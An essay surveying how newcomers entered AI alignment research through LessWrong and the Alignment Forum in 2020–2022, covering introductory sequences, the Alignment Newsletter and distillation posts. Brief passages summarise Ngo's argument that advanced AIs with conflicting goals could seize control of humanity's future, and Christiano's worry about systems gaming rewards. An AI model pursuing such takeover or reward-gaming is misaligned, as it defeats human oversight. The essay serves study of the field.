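# The AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong as Ways into Alignment Research, 2020–2022

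## The two websites and the field around them in 2020

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are websites where people publish and discuss alignment research, which is work on making advanced AI systems do what people intend or value. LessWrong is a public discussion site on rationality and AI where anyone may register and post, subject to moderation. The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018, shows a filtered subset of LessWrong's alignment posts and comments. Between 2020 and 2022, many people without an alignment job or a supervisor used the two sites to enter the field. They started by reading, then began to write, and some found funding or work through their writing.

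### A small field with few teachers

Alignment researchers in 2020 were mostly thinking about how to get AI systems far more capable than any that then existed to pursue what their builders meant and not some proxy for it. Some worked on agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of what agents are and how they reason, while others ran experiments on machine learning systems. Vox reported that about 50 people worldwide did technical work of this kind full-time in 2020. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) includes that figure among several earlier counts and gives its own estimate of about 300 for 2022. A sequel, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates about 600. These are careful guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn and the names on publications.

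A few organizations employed most of these people. Riedel and Deibel, who compiled the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), named four as the largest contributors of technical research: the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and the companies DeepMind and OpenAI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit older than any of them, was the main organization working on agent foundations. Three later employers of alignment researchers, Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, did not open until 2021.

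In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), a PhD student guessed that perhaps a third of the dedicated work went on at universities. Few departments taught the subject, though, because the field had no agreed list of problems. One possible aim discussed in *The role of academia in AI safety* is to give the field well-defined questions that journals and public grant-makers would recognize. The PhD student also mentioned the academic pressure to publish quickly and to conform, and thought the field was short of senior people who could train juniors. A commenter on the student's essay added that most people doing safety research in academia had advisers with little to offer on the long-term problem.

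The essay mainly argued the opposite. Its author started from an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, then guessed what share of their work overlapped with making present systems safe, and what share of that would carry over to far more advanced ones. Even with each unit of such work counted as 80% less useful than dedicated alignment research, the total was of the same order as the dedicated field's. The academic work listed included inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring an agent's goals from its behavior. The author warned readers not to trust the model's averages, and the same commenter credited the dedicated groups with something like 70% of the value produced. The dispute hardly mattered to a newcomer, because a student at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, one of the essay's examples, could have learned useful techniques without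 ever encountering the alignment problem. The center worked on several of the relevant topics without mentioning alignment.

Student groups at some universities now offer introductions to alignment. MIT's group, MAIA, offers *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week introductory reading group with teaching assistants. In 2020, a student looking for an introduction would more likely have started with a website.

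### From a closed mailing list to the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum replaced a much narrower site. Late in 2014, Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at MIRI, opened a then-unnamed forum that anyone could read but only invited people could post on. Fallenstein explained in *Welcome!* (2014) that LessWrong had hosted some similar discussions, but the research had never been entirely on topic there. MIRI also had results it had not yet published, because a stand-alone report needs so much motivation and context around the mathematics. Researchers could skip most of that on a forum whose readers already shared the background.

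The forum launched publicly on 18 March 2015 as the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, with MIRI's post *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). According to Patrick LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015), many early users had belonged to a closed email group on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, or had written about it on LessWrong. LaVictoire treated decision theory as on topic, along with corrigibility, the problem of building a system that lets its developers correct it. Effective altruism and human rationality were off topic, as were general advances in machine learning unless a writer applied them directly to MIRI's problems. Under the opening rules, an outsider's contribution stayed hidden from the public until two members had liked it.

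Raymond Arnold wrote in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta* (2018) that the old site was hard to maintain and made it harder to bring in new researchers. Its focus, agent foundations, was also only one approach among several, and Arnold's team wanted people with different approaches to talk to one another. The beta opened on 10 July 2018 as what Arnold called a "semi-private" forum, built on LessWrong's code. One LessWrong user objected that the new markings beside members' scores made status differences on the site more explicit.

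The thread under Arnold's announcement also shows an early sign of what the site could do for beginners. A reader asked why so many posts had appeared at once, and the answer was that the participants in MIRI's summer fellows program had spent the day turning their ideas into blog posts. A similar exercise the year before had produced about two posts, but this time readers complained that there were too many to digest.

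The full launch followed on 29 October 2018. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018), LessWrong's lead developer wrote that a core goal of the design was to make it easier for new people to start technical alignment research. The team commissioned three introductory series from researchers and released them at about a post a day. It also imported everything from the old forum, which then closed.

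### Why a forum and not a journal

The founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal instead, in a passage that the EA Forum (2020) reproduces in its entry on the site. They wanted to coordinate a large number of researchers who were spread over many organizations and pursuing quite different approaches, and they thought an online forum would help such a field settle on standards sooner. The LessWrong team explained the choice again in *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021): a post appears immediately, readers rate it, and anyone can link to it. The collected posts would also serve as the field's archive, where newcomers would find everything in one place.

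Speed is the strongest part of this case, because a researcher with a half-formed idea could get objections the same day. The claim about rating is weaker. The team itself put "peer review" in quotation marks, and an author could learn from a vote whether a reader approved, but not why. Comments could supply the reasons if someone with the right knowledge wrote one.

A survey of early users also suggests that a journal would have left out a good part of what they wanted to read. During the beta, the team asked 34 of them how often they would like to see various kinds of content if one post appeared each day. On the five-point scale, a 4 meant once every week or two, and a 5 meant a third of all posts. New theoretical research averaged 4.4, new machine learning research 4.2, informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions 4.1, and clearer explanations of existing research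 3.7. Journals have little room for the last two. The sample was small and self-interested, since most of these people were going to write for the site as well as read it.

### How the two sites fit together

The two sites share a codebase and database, and a single account works on both. The LessWrong team, whose organization is now called Lightcone Infrastructure, operates them. As of 2021, a board with representatives from the major alignment organizations oversaw large decisions about the Forum.

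Five words come up constantly in any account of the sites:

- A *post* is an article that a user publishes under their own account. It may be a page of notes or something the length of a paper.
- A *comment* is a reply beneath a post, or beneath another comment.
- A *sequence* is an ordered series of posts meant to be read together, like chapters.
- *Karma* is a score built from readers' votes. Posts, comments and users all have it, and the sites keep separate tallies.
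- *Promotion* is the act by which a Forum member or an administrator makes a LessWrong post or comment appear on the Alignment Forum.

Suppose a physics student registers on LessWrong and posts an objection to one step in *Embedded Agency*, a sequence by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Readers vote the post up to 20 karma. A Forum member finds the objection interesting and promotes the post to the Forum, so it now appears on both sites. LessWrong displays two scores for it, the general score of 20 and a second score, say 6, that counts only Forum votes. The Forum displays only the 6. The student can now answer comments on the post on both sites and vote on Forum content, but is still not a Forum member, and the student's next post will have to be promoted separately.

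Anything a member posts on the Forum, by contrast, automatically appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment on it. A beginner could therefore ask a researcher at DeepMind or MIRI a question under that researcher's own post, though the researcher didn't have to reply. At the launch, Habryka wrote that the best way to begin was to comment on Forum posts from LessWrong.

### How much people wrote, and how many of them

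In 2021, as the Forum neared its third anniversary, the LessWrong team reported in *Welcome & FAQ!* that several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, an average of roughly two posts and nine comments a day. The 34 people in the beta survey had predicted that together they would write about one post and three comments a day. The Forum had only 50 to 100 members at the time of the report, so a good share of the contributors must have contributed without being members.

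The 2020 essay on academia gives a lower figure of 94 people who had posted on the Forum since late 2018. Its author knew 37 of them to be full-time researchers. The essay's figure covers people who had posted, while the team's seems to also include commenters and another year of growth.

Most authors wrote very little. About 80 people posted on the Forum in a six-month stretch of 2022, and the pattern of their output, as *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* describes it, roughly follows Lotka's law, a rule of thumb about productivity in research fields. If *C* authors write one post each, the number who write *X* posts is

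*Y* = *C* / *X*^2.3

So about a fifth as many people write two posts as write one, and about a twelfth as many write three. Summing the formula over all values of *X* implies that about 70% of authors posted only once in the period. John Wentworth, an independent researcher (someone who works outside any university, company or institute, usually on grants), was at the high end of the distribution and posted more than the formula predicts.

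### The usual steps, and the other ways in

The LessWrong team's advice to beginners in 2021 was to read four introductory sequences, ask questions in the comments, and then write up some thoughts on LessWrong for feedback. At least one person who arrived late that year followed the reading list to the letter, and later told the team that its first item had been a confusing place to start. Taken together with what people did once they had begun to post, the path usually went like this:

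1. Read the recommended sequences and ask questions beneath them.
2. Write a post on LessWrong, often an explanation of somebody else's research before any original work.
3. Answer the comments, and revise or abandon the idea.
4. Get a post onto the Alignment Forum, through promotion or, from August 2021, by submitting it there directly for review.
5. Show the posts to a grant-maker or an employer, or turn them into a paper.

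Many people skipped steps or never used the sites. Some came through a PhD, some through university groups or summer programs, and from early 2021 some through a structured reading course that began in Cambridge. It is hard to say how much credit the websites deserve. The nearest thing to a measurement is a survey that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field, ran in autumn 2020. It asked about 200 people what had helped them into longtermist work, meaning work aimed at improving the far future, including AI safety. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* placed LessWrong in a "second tier" of influences. Those ranked above it included the careers advisers 80,000 Hours, local and university effective altruism groups, FHI, and the writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Respondents gave discussion platforms and meetup groups together only about 10% of the credit, compared with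 30% for conversations and other direct contact with particular people.

The survey is poorly suited to this question. Its respondents were successful people whom the funder or its advisers already knew, many of them did not work on AI, and Rose thought that most of the influences it recorded dated from 2015 to 2018, before the Forum had much on it. The categories also overlap. Yudkowsky wrote much of his best-known work on LessWrong, yet the survey scored his writing and the site separately. Open Philanthropy found that none of the 34 influences received more than 10% of the total points, which is consistent with the experience of the 2018 summer fellows. MIRI's program had brought them together, but what other researchers saw of their work was a day's worth of posts on the new forum.

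## Learning the field by reading: sequences and the Alignment Newsletter

In *Welcome & FAQ!*, the LessWrong team gave beginners a reading list of four items: *Embedded Agency* by Garrabrant and Demski, *Iterated Amplification* by Paul Christiano, *Value Learning* by Rohin Shah, and *AGI Safety from First Principles* by Richard Ngo. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can.) The first three were the series the team had commissioned for the Forum's launch, so they were almost three years old by August 2021. Ngo's dates from September 2020.

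The team chose the sequences to cover "several different paradigms of thought". They do, but their authors disagreed about the central problem and wrote for different readers, so finishing one sequence did little to prepare someone for the next.

### The four sequences

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), the text version of their sequence, Demski and Garrabrant explore how an agent could reason well about a world that contains it. Most theories of rational choice place the agent outside the world. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this easier case with Alexei, a character playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, can hold the entire game in his head, and never needs to think about himself. A second character, Emmy, lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a complete model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything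 else, so she can improve or break herself. Her decisions are also part of the world she is trying to predict.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a good mathematical theory for Alexei. It describes an agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those produced by shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody has an equivalent theory for Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant divide what is missing into four connected problems: how she should choose, how she can model something larger than herself, how she can create a smarter successor that keeps her goals, and how she can stop parts of herself from working against the whole.

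Their example of the trouble with choosing is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It decides by searching for proofs about what would follow from each choice. If it proves that taking the $5 would leave it with more money than taking the $10, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. The agent also knows its own source code, as Emmy might. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though one would expect it to take the $10.

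The culprit is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Write □*P* for "*P* is provable". The theorem is

□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*

By Löb's theorem, if you can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true, you can prove *P*. Let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". Suppose a proof of *P* exists. The agent finds it, compares $5 with $0, and takes the $5. That makes the first half of *P* true. The second half is also true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent did not take the $10. So a proof of *P* would make *P* true. The agent can prove this itself, so it can prove *P*, and it takes the $5.

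An agent that uses probabilities in place of proofs gets stuck sooner. To calculate what it should expect from taking the $10, it has to divide by the probability that it will take the $10, which is zero if it already knows that it won't.

In the comments, readers proposed ways to block the proof. One asked whether a weaker logic, in which a falsehood does not imply everything, would work. Another doubted that a real agent could ever be certain of its own code; without that certainty, it would have a reason to keep looking. These reasonable questions give some idea of who was reading. To follow the argument, a beginner needed some formal logic, some probability theory and a tolerance for puzzles about prediction, and could still finish without a clear picture of how the topic fit into the field. Under *Embedded Agents*, the illustrated opening post, a reader asked what percentage of the alignment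 problem the work represented and what the other large pieces were. The person who replied began by warning that the answer was incomplete.

Christiano starts with a problem more familiar to a machine learning student, which is how to train a system to do a job better than any person can. If developers train it to imitate people, it will be about as good as people. If they reward it for results, it may find ways to score well that nobody wanted, and a human overseer may not be able to tell. Iterated amplification is a proposal for exceeding human ability while keeping human oversight.

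Suppose a person trains a system to do a personal assistant's work by imitation. The system is no smarter than its trainer, but it is much faster, and the trainer can run many copies at once. The trainer gives one copy the client's calendar, another the lunch order and a third the household budget, then combines their answers. This step is called amplification, because the trainer and the copies together do better work than the trainer could alone. The trainer then trains a second system to imitate the team's output quickly and with less computation, and uses copies of that system to form a stronger team. A third system then learns to imitate that team.

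One commenter on an early account of the scheme illustrated the growth with an example in which the first system is a rock, which contributes nothing, and every team consists of one person and two copies of the latest system. After *n* rounds, the system is imitating a group of 2^*n* − 1 people, which is one person after the first round, three after the second, seven after the third, and 1,023 after the tenth.

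Training a fast system to imitate a slow one loses some ability each time. (Machine learning researchers call this training distillation, a word that LessWrong users also apply to explanatory posts.) If amplification adds *a* to the system's ability and distillation removes *d*, the scheme makes progress only while *a* is larger than *d*. It also requires that neither step introduce aims the trainer doesn't share, and that people can break any hard problem into pieces a less able assistant could manage. Whether these conditions could be met was an open question in 2018, and Christiano presented the scheme as a research program, not a finished method.

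Christiano wrote that the posts in *Iterated Amplification* would be easier for readers who had a working understanding of machine learning, statistics and online learning (methods that learn from data as it arrives), and who knew other work on alignment. Other readers could start anyway and skip what they didn't follow. The order was also flexible. According to the outline, the core of the sequence is the third of its five parts. That part opens with four posts describing variants of one idea, and readers could pick whichever they found clearest and skim the rest.

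That is a lot of discretion to give someone who doesn't yet know the subject. Chi Nguyen, a research fellow at FHI in the summer of 2019 with no background in computer science or AI safety, spent about four weeks on the agenda and judged that the sequence "can be quite difficult to understand". Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) includes Christiano's corrections word for word, some of them on basic points. For instance, Nguyen had written that the aim was an AI that doesn't make catastrophic mistakes, and Christiano replied that it was only to avoid catastrophes that the AI intends.

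Value learning is the idea that an AI could work out what people want by watching what they do. In the ambitious version, developers would infer a complete utility function, which gives every possible outcome a numerical score, and have the AI maximize it. Adrià Garriga Alonso assigned the first part of the sequence as reading for a two-hour seminar at Cambridge in February 2019. The announcement, *Ambitious Value Learning* (Garriga Alonso, 2019), called this approach the "traditional" agenda of AI safety. To anyone who pictures advanced AI as pursuing long-term goals, the approach can look like almost the only solution.

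Shah assembled the sequence to argue against it, largely from posts that other people had written. One of them, Stuart Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, argues that behavior alone can't show what a person values. For example, a chess player who loses a game may have wanted to win and played badly, but the same moves fit a player who wanted to lose and played perfectly, or one who had no preference and was following a habit. Each explanation combines a set of values with a way of turning values into actions, and behavior reveals only the combination. Reversing both the values and the way the person pursues them produces exactly the same behavior. More observations don't help, because the new moves fit both explanations too. To choose between them, a developer has to assume something about how people fall short of their own goals, and a wrong assumption yields wrong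 values.

The next part of *Value Learning* examines the arguments for thinking of AI in terms of utility functions at all. Shah's main point is that a utility function can fit any behavior. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. So a proof that a rational agent must act as if it had a utility function doesn't show that it will pursue goals in the way people worry about. If that is right, there might be safe designs that don't try to capture human values in full.

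Shah's sequence was the most useful of the three early ones for learning how alignment researchers argued, because a newcomer could see an old assumption stated, attacked and partly replaced. Readers got more from it if they already knew about utility functions, inverse reinforcement learning and the view Shah was disputing.

Ngo asks the question that a stranger to the field would ask first, which is why anyone should expect AGI to be dangerous. Ngo was dissatisfied with the existing answers. The early ones predated modern machine learning, and the recent ones were short and scattered. *AGI Safety from First Principles* sets out what Ngo calls the "second species" argument, which has four steps:

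1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. They will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

The analogy is with humans and other animals. Humans run the planet because they are better than other species at cooperating and making technology, and if AIs become better still, humans could end up as the second most powerful species. Ngo examines each step of the argument separately, as a claim that could be wrong. On the third, for example, one worry is that training may reward the right behavior but leave a system with the wrong motive. A system that did well in training by collecting resources may come to want resources for their own sake.

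Ngo's sequence required almost no preparation. *Recommended Resources*, a reading list from an alignment project called the Turing Prize (not the computing award), puts it under "Start here if you're new", with an estimated reading time of two hours. The LessWrong team put it last in the FAQ's list, so a beginner would have done better to read that list in reverse order.

### What beginners made of the list

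The person who followed the list to the letter in late 2021 said in a comment under the FAQ that it was the first clear advice they had found, so they began with the illustrated version of *Embedded Agency*. They came to appreciate it later, but thought the drawings made it a more confusing introduction than the text. MIRI's page for the sequence describes the hand-drawn version as shorter, which may be part of the reason. Demski and Garrabrant had substantially updated every version in August 2020, but the illustrated one still contained less explanation.

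The same commenter had taken some time to realize that there was important reading beyond the four sequences. They suggested adding two courses, AGI Safety Fundamentals and the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB). Someone else later wrote that the list had become even more outdated. It had nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, and Christiano's own research had moved well beyond iterated amplification.

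Another newcomer had already run into that last problem. The FAQ had sent them to Christiano's sequence, which they were enjoying until they noticed that many of the posts dated from 2018 and that Christiano seemed to have taken up a different approach in March 2021. They left a comment under the sequence headed *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* Christiano replied at length, with an explanation that the sequence didn't contain. Christiano wrote that iterated amplification was still a plausible way to train very capable systems, but that there seemed to be limits on what such systems could learn to do. The newer idea, imitative generalization, was an attempt to get past those limits on very similar assumptions. Christiano considered both to be training strategies rather than paradigms, and said the paradigm was the method of looking for cases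 in which a strategy would fail and then devising a better one.

The site's administrators agreed with the complaints about the reading list. One had been meaning to update the page but hadn't gotten around to it, although a lot of good material had come out in the previous year and a half. Another offered to lightly edit and post any replacement paragraph a reader wrote. In late 2026 the FAQ still lists the same four sequences in the same order.

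A survey from the summer of 2022 suggests that the two commenters were not unusual. The host of AXRP, a podcast of interviews with alignment researchers, asked people to rate 24 resources, including the three older sequences but not Ngo's. One question was how likely they would be to recommend each resource to a friend just getting into the field, from 0 (a probability below 20%) to 4 (above 80%). Professional technical alignment researchers gave AGI Safety Fundamentals an average of 3.7, Robert Miles's YouTube videos 3.4 and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* 3.2. None of the three sequences averaged more than 2.8. People trying to enter the field had almost the same favorites and gave the sequences no more than 2.6.

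Only 99 people submitted usable ratings, and only 30 of all participants were paid researchers, so small differences between average ratings mean little. The sequences did better with people who already spent some time on alignment problems. That group's average ratings put *Embedded Agency* among the six most useful resources, level with the Alignment Newsletter. The Forum's team seems to have recommended what its members valued rather than what newcomers needed. It may be relevant that Ngo wrote the original curriculum of AGI Safety Fundamentals, the resource that both groups liked best for beginners.

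### A weekly guide to everything else

The four sequences were fixed, but new posts reached the Forum every day, and much of the relevant research appeared elsewhere, in machine learning papers and on company blogs. Many people relied on Rohin Shah to help them keep up.

In early 2018, when Shah was a PhD student at CHAI, someone at a CHAI seminar suggested that members take turns collecting new papers for one another. Shah already kept such a collection and volunteered to do the job alone. The Alignment Newsletter ran internally for almost two months before the first public issue went out on 9 April 2018, to Shah and one test recipient. Later issues also appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and Robert Miles recorded an audio version.

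Each entry had a summary of a paper or post and, usually, a separate opinion. Shah reserved the summary for claims the original authors would agree with and used the opinion for Shah's own beliefs, whether or not the authors shared them. Authors often saw both before publication.

One entry from the spring of 2021, for example, covered a robotics paper by Zhangjie Cao, Minae Kwon and colleagues. The summary begins with a robot that has learned to pass people on the right and whose builders now want it to pass on the left. They can't shift its path gradually, because at some point the path would run into the person. Cao, Kwon and colleagues argue that retraining a system for a new task can fail for the same reason. Their remedy is to remove the penalty for collisions in a simulation, let the system learn the new route, and then gradually restore the penalty. In the accompanying opinion, Shah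 wondered whether the problem would shrink as neural networks grew, since a large network that already compared passing on the left and right might need only a small change to choose left. A newcomer could learn in a few minutes what the paper was about and how an experienced researcher would begin to question it.

Shah put every entry in a public spreadsheet and considered this the real product, with the weekly email as a list of changes to it. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) suggests three ways to use the spreadsheet. Someone reviewing a topic could go to the relevant category and use the summaries to decide which papers to read in full. Someone who found an interesting title could look it up there first, since the summary would usually be more helpful than the paper's own abstract. Someone with an idea could search for related words to find out who had written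 about it, which was especially useful for ideas that had never appeared in a journal and that Google Scholar would miss.

A second-year college student wrote in the comments that they looked up whatever was unclear in a summary and had begun to build up some knowledge that way. When they had no time for that, skimming an issue reminded them how interesting the field was. Shah had joked that some people might subscribe to feel like part of an elite group, and the student admitted that this might be true of them so far.

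### Who read it and what it was worth

Shah published figures in April 2019 and again in April 2021. The numbers of people opening and clicking follow from the percentages:

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Opened a typical issue | just over 50% | about 39% |
| Number opening | about 450 | about 950 |
| Clicked a link | 10–15% | about 4% |
| Number clicking | about 90–130 | about 100 |

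In two years the number of people opening an issue doubled, while the number going on to an original source hardly changed. Shah offered several harmless explanations, such as that later subscribers are usually less keen than the first ones and that issues had come to contain fewer links. Another explanation was that the summaries had become good enough to replace the originals. The EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry listed over 2,600 subscribers in December 2021, and revisions in March and May 2022 left that number unchanged, so growth had probably slowed.

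Even the first figure was puzzling because it was several times the size of the field. Shah thought that researchers in technical safety, strategy and policy could account for 100 to 200 subscribers at most. A random sample of 25 subscribers didn't settle who the others were. It included four members of the existential risk community, three students, six researchers with no publicly visible interest in the subject, and five people who couldn't be traced. One reader estimated that roughly 1,000 people were considering a career in the field, assuming that the effective altruism movement had about 10,000 members, that 16% of them considered AI a top priority, and that half of those were thinking about such a career. Shah would have guessed 100 to 200. Either way, it seems likely that people hoping to enter the field outnumbered the people already in it.

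Shah started the newsletter mainly to keep researchers informed about work outside their own specialties. Shah also expected it to help newcomers a little by letting them build up knowledge without a mentor, but was less sure of this benefit a year later. Each issue took Shah about 15 hours, or 700 to 800 hours over the first year, of which 300 to 400 would otherwise have gone to something else. That was as much time as Shah had spent on two research projects together. A better reputation for Shah and CHAI would not have justified the time by itself. Shah's best guess was that readers were getting much more out of the newsletter than that, though there was a real chance that a careful estimate would show it wasn't worth the time. People in the field kept thanking Shah, but a comment on the content arrived only once every three or four weeks.

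A 2021 reader survey drew 66 responses, at least one of them a duplicate. On a five-point scale from "Useless" to "This is amazing", the newsletter as a whole averaged 4.47, its ordinary summaries 4.27, and its opinions 3.95. The long summaries that filled an entire issue averaged lowest, at 3.88. The benefit respondents mentioned most often was keeping up with the field, especially with articles that were not on the Alignment Forum. Fewer than 3% of subscribers answered, and people who already worked in the field were much more likely to answer than others. The survey is therefore decent evidence that professionals liked the newsletter, but it doesn't establish how much beginners learned from it.

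The AXRP survey did include beginners. Among people trying to move into alignment, the newsletter ranked second of 24 resources in total usefulness, behind the 80,000 Hours podcast. Total usefulness is a resource's average rating multiplied by the number of people who had used it. The newsletter ranked so high mainly because many people in this group had used it, and it did not make the top of their list by average rating. Paid researchers, the readers Shah had in mind, found it more useful, giving it 3.2 out of 4, higher than any other resource except a research program called AI Safety Camp.

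### Depending on one reader's judgment

For a while the newsletter looked as if it might become an institution. Ngo and Dan Hendrycks began contributing summaries in the autumn of 2018. During the summer of 2019 Shah could manage an issue only every two weeks, and in August he advertised for more writers. By September the newsletter had eight active summarizers, a formal application process and optional pay, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), and Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher. The weekly schedule resumed. But most of the new writers produced a fair number of summaries and then gradually stopped contributing, and by April 2021 Shah was again writing nearly everything.

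Shah decided not to recruit again, partly because the newsletter had changed. Early summaries had mostly been advertisements that told researchers what a paper found so they could decide whether to read it. Later ones were increasingly explanations, which defined jargon and added examples so that readers could understand the main insight without opening the paper. The explanations suited beginners better, but they took longer to write and there were fewer of them, even though the field was producing more research than ever. Shah therefore left out more work, and acknowledged choosing articles partly by how well they fitted Shah's own understanding of alignment. By then the newsletter was less useful to readers who wanted an overview of the whole field than it had been two years earlier.

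Some of the newsletter's gaps were predictable. Shah often skipped good work in agent foundations because it was hard to understand, so a newcomer who knew the field mainly through the newsletter would have underestimated how much of it MIRI's approach made up. The newsletter also contained few critical views, because Shah avoided strong public criticism and put harsher remarks in a private edition for CHAI. This was partly because Shah predicted that talking to a disliked paper's authors would lead to a better opinion of the paper about 90% of the time. The policy was considerate and probably fair to the authors, but an outsider who read only the public edition could not tell whether a mild opinion meant approval or tact.

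Shah worried about information cascades, in which people adopt a belief because everyone around them seems to hold it, and each new believer makes it look better supported. Almost everyone in the field was reading the same summaries. Shah concluded that the danger was small, because many researchers still held the picture of AI risk associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which the newsletter had consistently opposed. One commenter added that readers were unlikely to mistake Shah's opinions for the authors' because they appeared under separate headings. Shah replied that people still believe journalists uncritically. The risk was presumably greater for beginners than for established researchers, who had their own views to weigh against Shah's, but nobody studied the effect on beginners.

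Because the Alignment Newsletter relied on Shah, it stopped when Shah stopped writing. After a gap of some months, issue 172 appeared in July 2022 with an apology. Shah, who had by then moved to DeepMind, had been busy and was also "a bit tired of writing it". Shah said there would be more issues but did not promise a weekly one. Issue 172 listed job openings, prizes and deadlines. Issue 173, on DeepMind's recent language models, followed the same month, and its audio version, dated 21 July 2022, is still the newest episode listed on MyPodcastData in 2026. In that issue, Shah recommended a long career guide by Charlie Rogers-Smith over Shah's own FAQ for people who wanted to enter the field.

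### Annual reviews, field guides and courses

Newsletter readers could also consult a review that a pseudonymous writer called Larks published every winter from 2016 to 2021, covering what each AI safety organization had produced that year. Larks wrote for donors and compared each group's output with its budget, but the reviews also served as a catalog of the year's research. Shah said the 2020 edition starkly demonstrated how much the newsletter didn't cover. When a reader asked for an annual digest of the most important papers, Shah suggested picking the most interesting titles from Larks's review and looking up their summaries in the spreadsheet. That way the reader would also get a second person's view of what mattered.

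Other writers tried to map the field as it stood at one moment. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, from 2022, describes the problem each research group was working on, its approach and its approximate size. One entry covers a team of about four to six people that had started that spring. The guide also points to earlier surveys, among them Neel Nanda's overview of the alignment landscape and Evan Hubinger's comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. Such a guide answered the question that the reader of *Embedded Agents* had asked about how the pieces fit together, but it went out of date quickly.

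No single publication replaced the newsletter. Hendrycks, one of Shah's first contributors, had started an ML Safety Newsletter, and in October 2022 another group announced a digest called *The ML Safety Updates*. Later compilations such as the EA Forum's *list of ai safety newsletters and other resources* include many newsletters, blogs and courses. For newcomers, the more important successor was AGI Safety Fundamentals, which BlueDot Impact came to run. It had a syllabus in a sensible order and someone whose job was to keep it current. *Resources that (I think) new alignment researchers should know about* recommends starting there and finishing the eight-week course in one to four weeks, leaving time to think and write.

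## Explaining other people's research: distillation posts

On LessWrong, a distillation is a post that explains existing research more clearly or briefly than the original. A beginner who had finished a course or a few sequences could write a useful one about a hard-to-follow paper or post without having an original idea. The entries in the Alignment Newsletter were short distillations by an experienced reader. Beginners more often wrote distillations to check their own understanding.

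One researcher recalled spending a few months on "unoriginal pedagogy" when they first decided to learn about the field, and called it a great way to learn. The same person suspected that some later explanatory posts had taught their author more than they would teach anyone else. Courses and training programs also encouraged people to explain existing work. In 2022 one student was explaining deep Q-networks, a method for training game-playing AI, as a project for AGI Safety Fundamentals. Another writer posted a distillation of Evan Hubinger's ideas for SERI MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors.

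LessWrong's page *Distillation & Pedagogy* quotes an essay on "research debt" by Chris Olah, who founded the machine learning journal Distill. Olah argues that researchers save time by publishing ideas in rough form, with poor explanations and awkward notation, which makes more work for everyone who reads them later. Established researchers wanted some explanations, but not as much as they wanted new results. In the Forum's beta survey, explanations had scored 3.7 out of 5, against 4.4 for new theory. That put them fourth of the eight types of content listed in *Welcome & FAQ!*, ahead of discussion of basic questions about advanced AI (3.3) and forecasts of when AGI would arrive (2.2). The early users who answered presumably needed explanations less than beginners did, so beginners may well have wanted more.

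### What Wentworth asked for

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, published *Call For Distillers* on 4 April 2022. Wentworth thought many technical alignment researchers were "bad-to-mediocre" at explaining their ideas to other people, and that even the better writers spent a lot of time on it. One of Wentworth's own posts, on the mathematics of abstraction, came out about two months after the rough math was done because the result was so hard to explain. Wentworth still didn't think the explanation was very good, and had not yet managed to write a post on why the result was interesting.

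Wentworth's remedy was for some people to specialize in explaining. An independent distiller would take published research and explain its purpose, invent new examples, and find the intuitive story behind the argument. Robert Miles already did similar work on YouTube, though for a broader audience than Wentworth had in mind. An adjunct distiller would work directly with one researcher or a small team, regularly writing up their ideas. This would save the researchers time, and a good example might speed up their research. Mark Xu had written up ideas for Hubinger and Paul Christiano, apparently as preparation for doing technical research.

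Adjunct and independent distillers both need to be able to make up examples while reading a mathematical argument, pick out its central idea, and convey it in words or drawings. They also have to do most of the work of making the research understandable, so that neither the researcher nor the reader has to spend hours on it. An adjunct distiller must write quickly, without much perfectionism, and find a researcher willing to take them on, while an independent distiller must work with little help.

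Few people have all these skills when they start, and Wentworth warned that a newcomer might need practice before producing anything very good. He therefore asked for distillers, not just distillations. Someone who explains one paper to learn it and then moves on to original research stops at about the point where their explanations begin to improve. Wentworth expected many people to follow Xu's path anyway, but thought that those who kept distilling would become better at it.

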